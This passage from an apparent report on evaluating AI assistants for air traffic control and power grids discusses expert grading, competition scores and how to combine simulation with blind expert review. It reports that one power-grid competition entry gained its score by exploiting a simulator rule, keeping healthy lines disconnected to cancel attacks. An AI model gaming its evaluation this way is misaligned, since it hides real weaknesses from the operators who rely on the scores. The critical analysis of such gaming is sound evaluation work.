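The absence of losses of separation is also weak evidence of safety. If a program completes three runs without a loss, losses could still occur in up to 63% of its runs, at the 95% confidence level. Failures to ensure separation are more common than losses, so instructors can learn more from a few runs by looking for these failures.

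Developers can build this standard into a program once instructors have pointed it out. The safety term in the action-stacking reward, for example, assumes that nobody gives another instruction. Kent and colleagues are developing Mallard, a rules-based program that simulates its plans up to an hour ahead. It is designed to accept only plans that keep aircraft apart despite slow pilots, changes in the wind and a 15-minute loss of communication. They have tested it on only a few of the course's exercises.

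### What the grades measure

Instructors can notice a danger that the reward omits, but they can also penalise a sound method because it is not the one they teach. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by asking what could go wrong and then simulating it. The comments on safety are well suited to this test. If an instructor says that Hawk failed to ensure separation, evaluators can rerun the traffic from that moment without giving the aircraft further instructions. If the aircraft come too close, the instructor has found a real fault.

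If the aircraft stay apart under every plausible disturbance, the objection is about technique. It may still be a good one, because controllers can monitor regular patterns more easily and a colleague who takes over the sector can see what the plan was. Evaluators could test this by changing controllers halfway through a run. If the new controller copes just as well with the unfamiliar plan, the program lost marks mainly for being different. Carvell and colleagues explain Falcon's controlling grade only in general terms, so it is unclear how much of the criticism was of this kind.

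Instructors will judge Mallard on "human-likeness" as well as on whether its solutions are acceptable. Human-likeness is worth measuring, but it should be scored separately because, like agreement with doctors, it penalises improvements as well as mistakes. Penalising improvements matters less for Mallard than for most assistants, because Mallard can only use the types of manoeuvre in a library that its designers wrote with experts.

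Hawk's second exam shows how feedback can improve a program and also fit it to its assessors. In January, the assessor wrote that Hawk made short-term plans and did not always consider the bigger picture. The developers changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier, position aircraft in advance and prioritise exit levels more. In August, every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor praised the early positioning.

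Reaching the exit levels is an improvement by any standard, because an aircraft either reaches the agreed level or doesn't. The planning grade is harder to interpret. The assessor justified it partly by saying that Hawk had shown "a consistent method of operation", and a different but equally safe method might have received less credit. Hawk also seems to have faced the same three exercises in the second round, after its developers had read the comments on the first. New exercises, graded by instructors from another college, would show how much of the improvement carries over. Carvell and colleagues report no second exam for Falcon, so their results don't show whether an optimiser would have gained as much from feedback.

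### Scoring survival and cost

The power-grid competitions judged programs by results, not by how closely they acted like human operators. The French grid operator RTE launched the series, Learning to Run a Power Network, in 2019. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which attracted more than 300 participants.

Each program ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, making a decision every five minutes. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, the mix of renewable and conventional power varied. The organisers converted the total operating cost for each week, including the cost of a blackout, into a score:

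| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| −100 | Immediate blackout |
| 0 | Same as doing nothing |
| 80 | Completed the week |
| 100 | Completed the week and cut operating costs by a further 20% |

A team from Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.3 points in the track with an opponent and 51.1 in the track with a varying power mix. The second-place program in the power-mix track scored 49.3 without any learning, by simulating 200 promising switching actions. Huawei's team began with a hand-built expert program that scored 40 to 45. A neural network trained to imitate that program scored about 40, and further training by reinforcement learning raised this to nearly 50. The score did not depend on how closely the network matched the expert program, so the network was not penalised for departing from it.

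The organisers called some of the winner's actions "super-human". In one December week, the opponent cut a major line at six in the morning. Over the next four hours, Baidu's program took 20 actions, some in combinations of three to five, and it was the only program to survive. Marot and colleagues say human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. They based the term "super-human" on this difficulty, not on a comparison with dispatchers facing the same attack.

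The same program then failed after a new attack that the organisers thought a human could probably have handled. They concluded that AI would be better as an assistant than in sole charge of a grid. They also hoped that it could show operators unfamiliar ways of using the network, which scoring it on its resemblance to operators would have discouraged.

### What the competition score left out

The score did not measure whether an operator could understand a five-action sequence in time to approve it. It also gave teams little practical reason to reduce costs once they had avoided a blackout. No team won any of the last 20 points, and Marot and colleagues wondered whether the task was too hard or the incentive too small. The scale was harsh near zero, where a difference of a few time steps could lower a program's score by up to 20 points.

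A program can also exploit the rules of a simulator. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition entry that completed 189 of 208 test scenarios. Operating cost made up 80% of the score, and the use of renewable energy made up 20%. Under the rules, the opponent cancels an attack in a region if any line it can target there is already out of service. The researchers therefore designed a policy that keeps one such line disconnected in each region.

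They acknowledge that this works only because of the rule. In reality, a storm could hit a region even if one of its lines was already off. A dispatcher reviewing the program's actions would probably ask at once why it kept disconnecting healthy lines, but the score could not flag those disconnections as questionable.

One edition took a step towards scoring the operator and assistant together. *Learning to run a power network with trust* describes a 2021 competition in which programs could warn an operator when they had little confidence in their own actions. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that a program whose grid failed gained points if it had raised a timely alarm, and more if it had identified the right one of three areas. Without such an alarm, it lost points. Each alarm used part of a limited attention budget, so a program could not raise them all the time. But the simulation represented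 the operator only as a number, and nobody tested whether a real dispatcher could have used the warning to save the grid.

### A combined evaluation

Expert grades and simulation scores have different weaknesses, so an evaluation should use both. It should also test the assistant with the people who will use it. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* describes a European project that has drawn up 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for power grids, railways and air traffic, covering trust and workload as well as technical performance. Almost any assistant will do well on some of so many indicators, so evaluators should decide before the tests which ones count most.

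Simulation makes it possible to look for rare failures. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) report in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* that Bluebird's simulator can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time. At that speed, 3,000 half-hour runs would take 30 hours. If none of them contained a loss of separation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the proportion of runs with such a loss would be about 0.1%, compared with 63% after three runs without one.

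Evaluators should vary the wind, the pilots' responses and the radio across tests, and report fuel use, exit conditions and the number of instructions separately. At least some tests should use a different simulator from the one the assistant trained in, to catch strategies that depend on a quirk of the training simulator's rules.

Evaluators can also test an assistant with live traffic data. Karp and Iannotta, in *Aerospace America*, describe a trial planned for 2026 in which a program receives live data and directs simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Evaluators would have to compare whole sessions, because the real and simulated traffic diverge once the program gives a different instruction from the controllers.

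Experts should judge the assistant blind. Evaluators should mix recordings of the assistant with recordings of experienced controllers, remove any labels and use the same display for all of them. Otherwise, experts may object to a sharp turn by a machine that they would forgive from a colleague. In Bluebird's exams, the instructors knew they were watching a program because the researchers had told them which parts of the human course did not apply.

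Experts may still recognise the assistant by its style. Evaluators can ask them to guess which runs came from a machine, then check whether the runs they suspected received lower grades than the simulated outcomes would justify. The experts should also judge separately whether each solution was safe and whether they would have chosen it. Some of the experts should come from a different control centre, where people may have different habits.

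**Agreement and disagreement.** Most proposals may simply match the operator's choice, so an average over all cases can hide the quality of the departures, as in this invented result for 100 conflicts:

| | Conflicts | Proposals that experts consider safe | Average saving compared with the operator (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant and operator agree | 90 | 88 | 0 |
| Assistant and operator disagree | 10 | 6 | 1.2 |
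| All | 100 | 94 | 0.12 |

The bottom row suggests that the assistant is safe but makes little difference. The middle row shows that its departures from operators' choices save a useful distance, but experts consider four in ten of them unsafe. Cases of agreement need checking too, because the two unsafe proposals in the top row may be mistakes that the assistant learned from operators. Evaluators may have to oversample disagreements to get enough to judge, then weight the results by how often disagreements occur.

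Controllers should work through comparable traffic with and without the assistant, in random order, and evaluators should also run the assistant alone. An exam for the program alone cannot show what a controller will do with its advice, and neither can a simulation in which every proposal takes effect.

The runs should be long enough for one accepted proposal to affect later decisions, unlike the short tests of acceptance in MUFASA and MAHALO. They should also include a few deliberately faulty proposals, to show whether controllers reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Pepper and colleagues describe an interface that would suit such tests, because controllers and programs can work in the same simulation and a controller can take over individual aircraft. Karp and Iannotta describe an earlier Bluebird trial in which a program controlled past traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet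 over London while human controllers handled the sector above. The controllers then commented on the program's performance, but they did not have to decide whether to take its advice.
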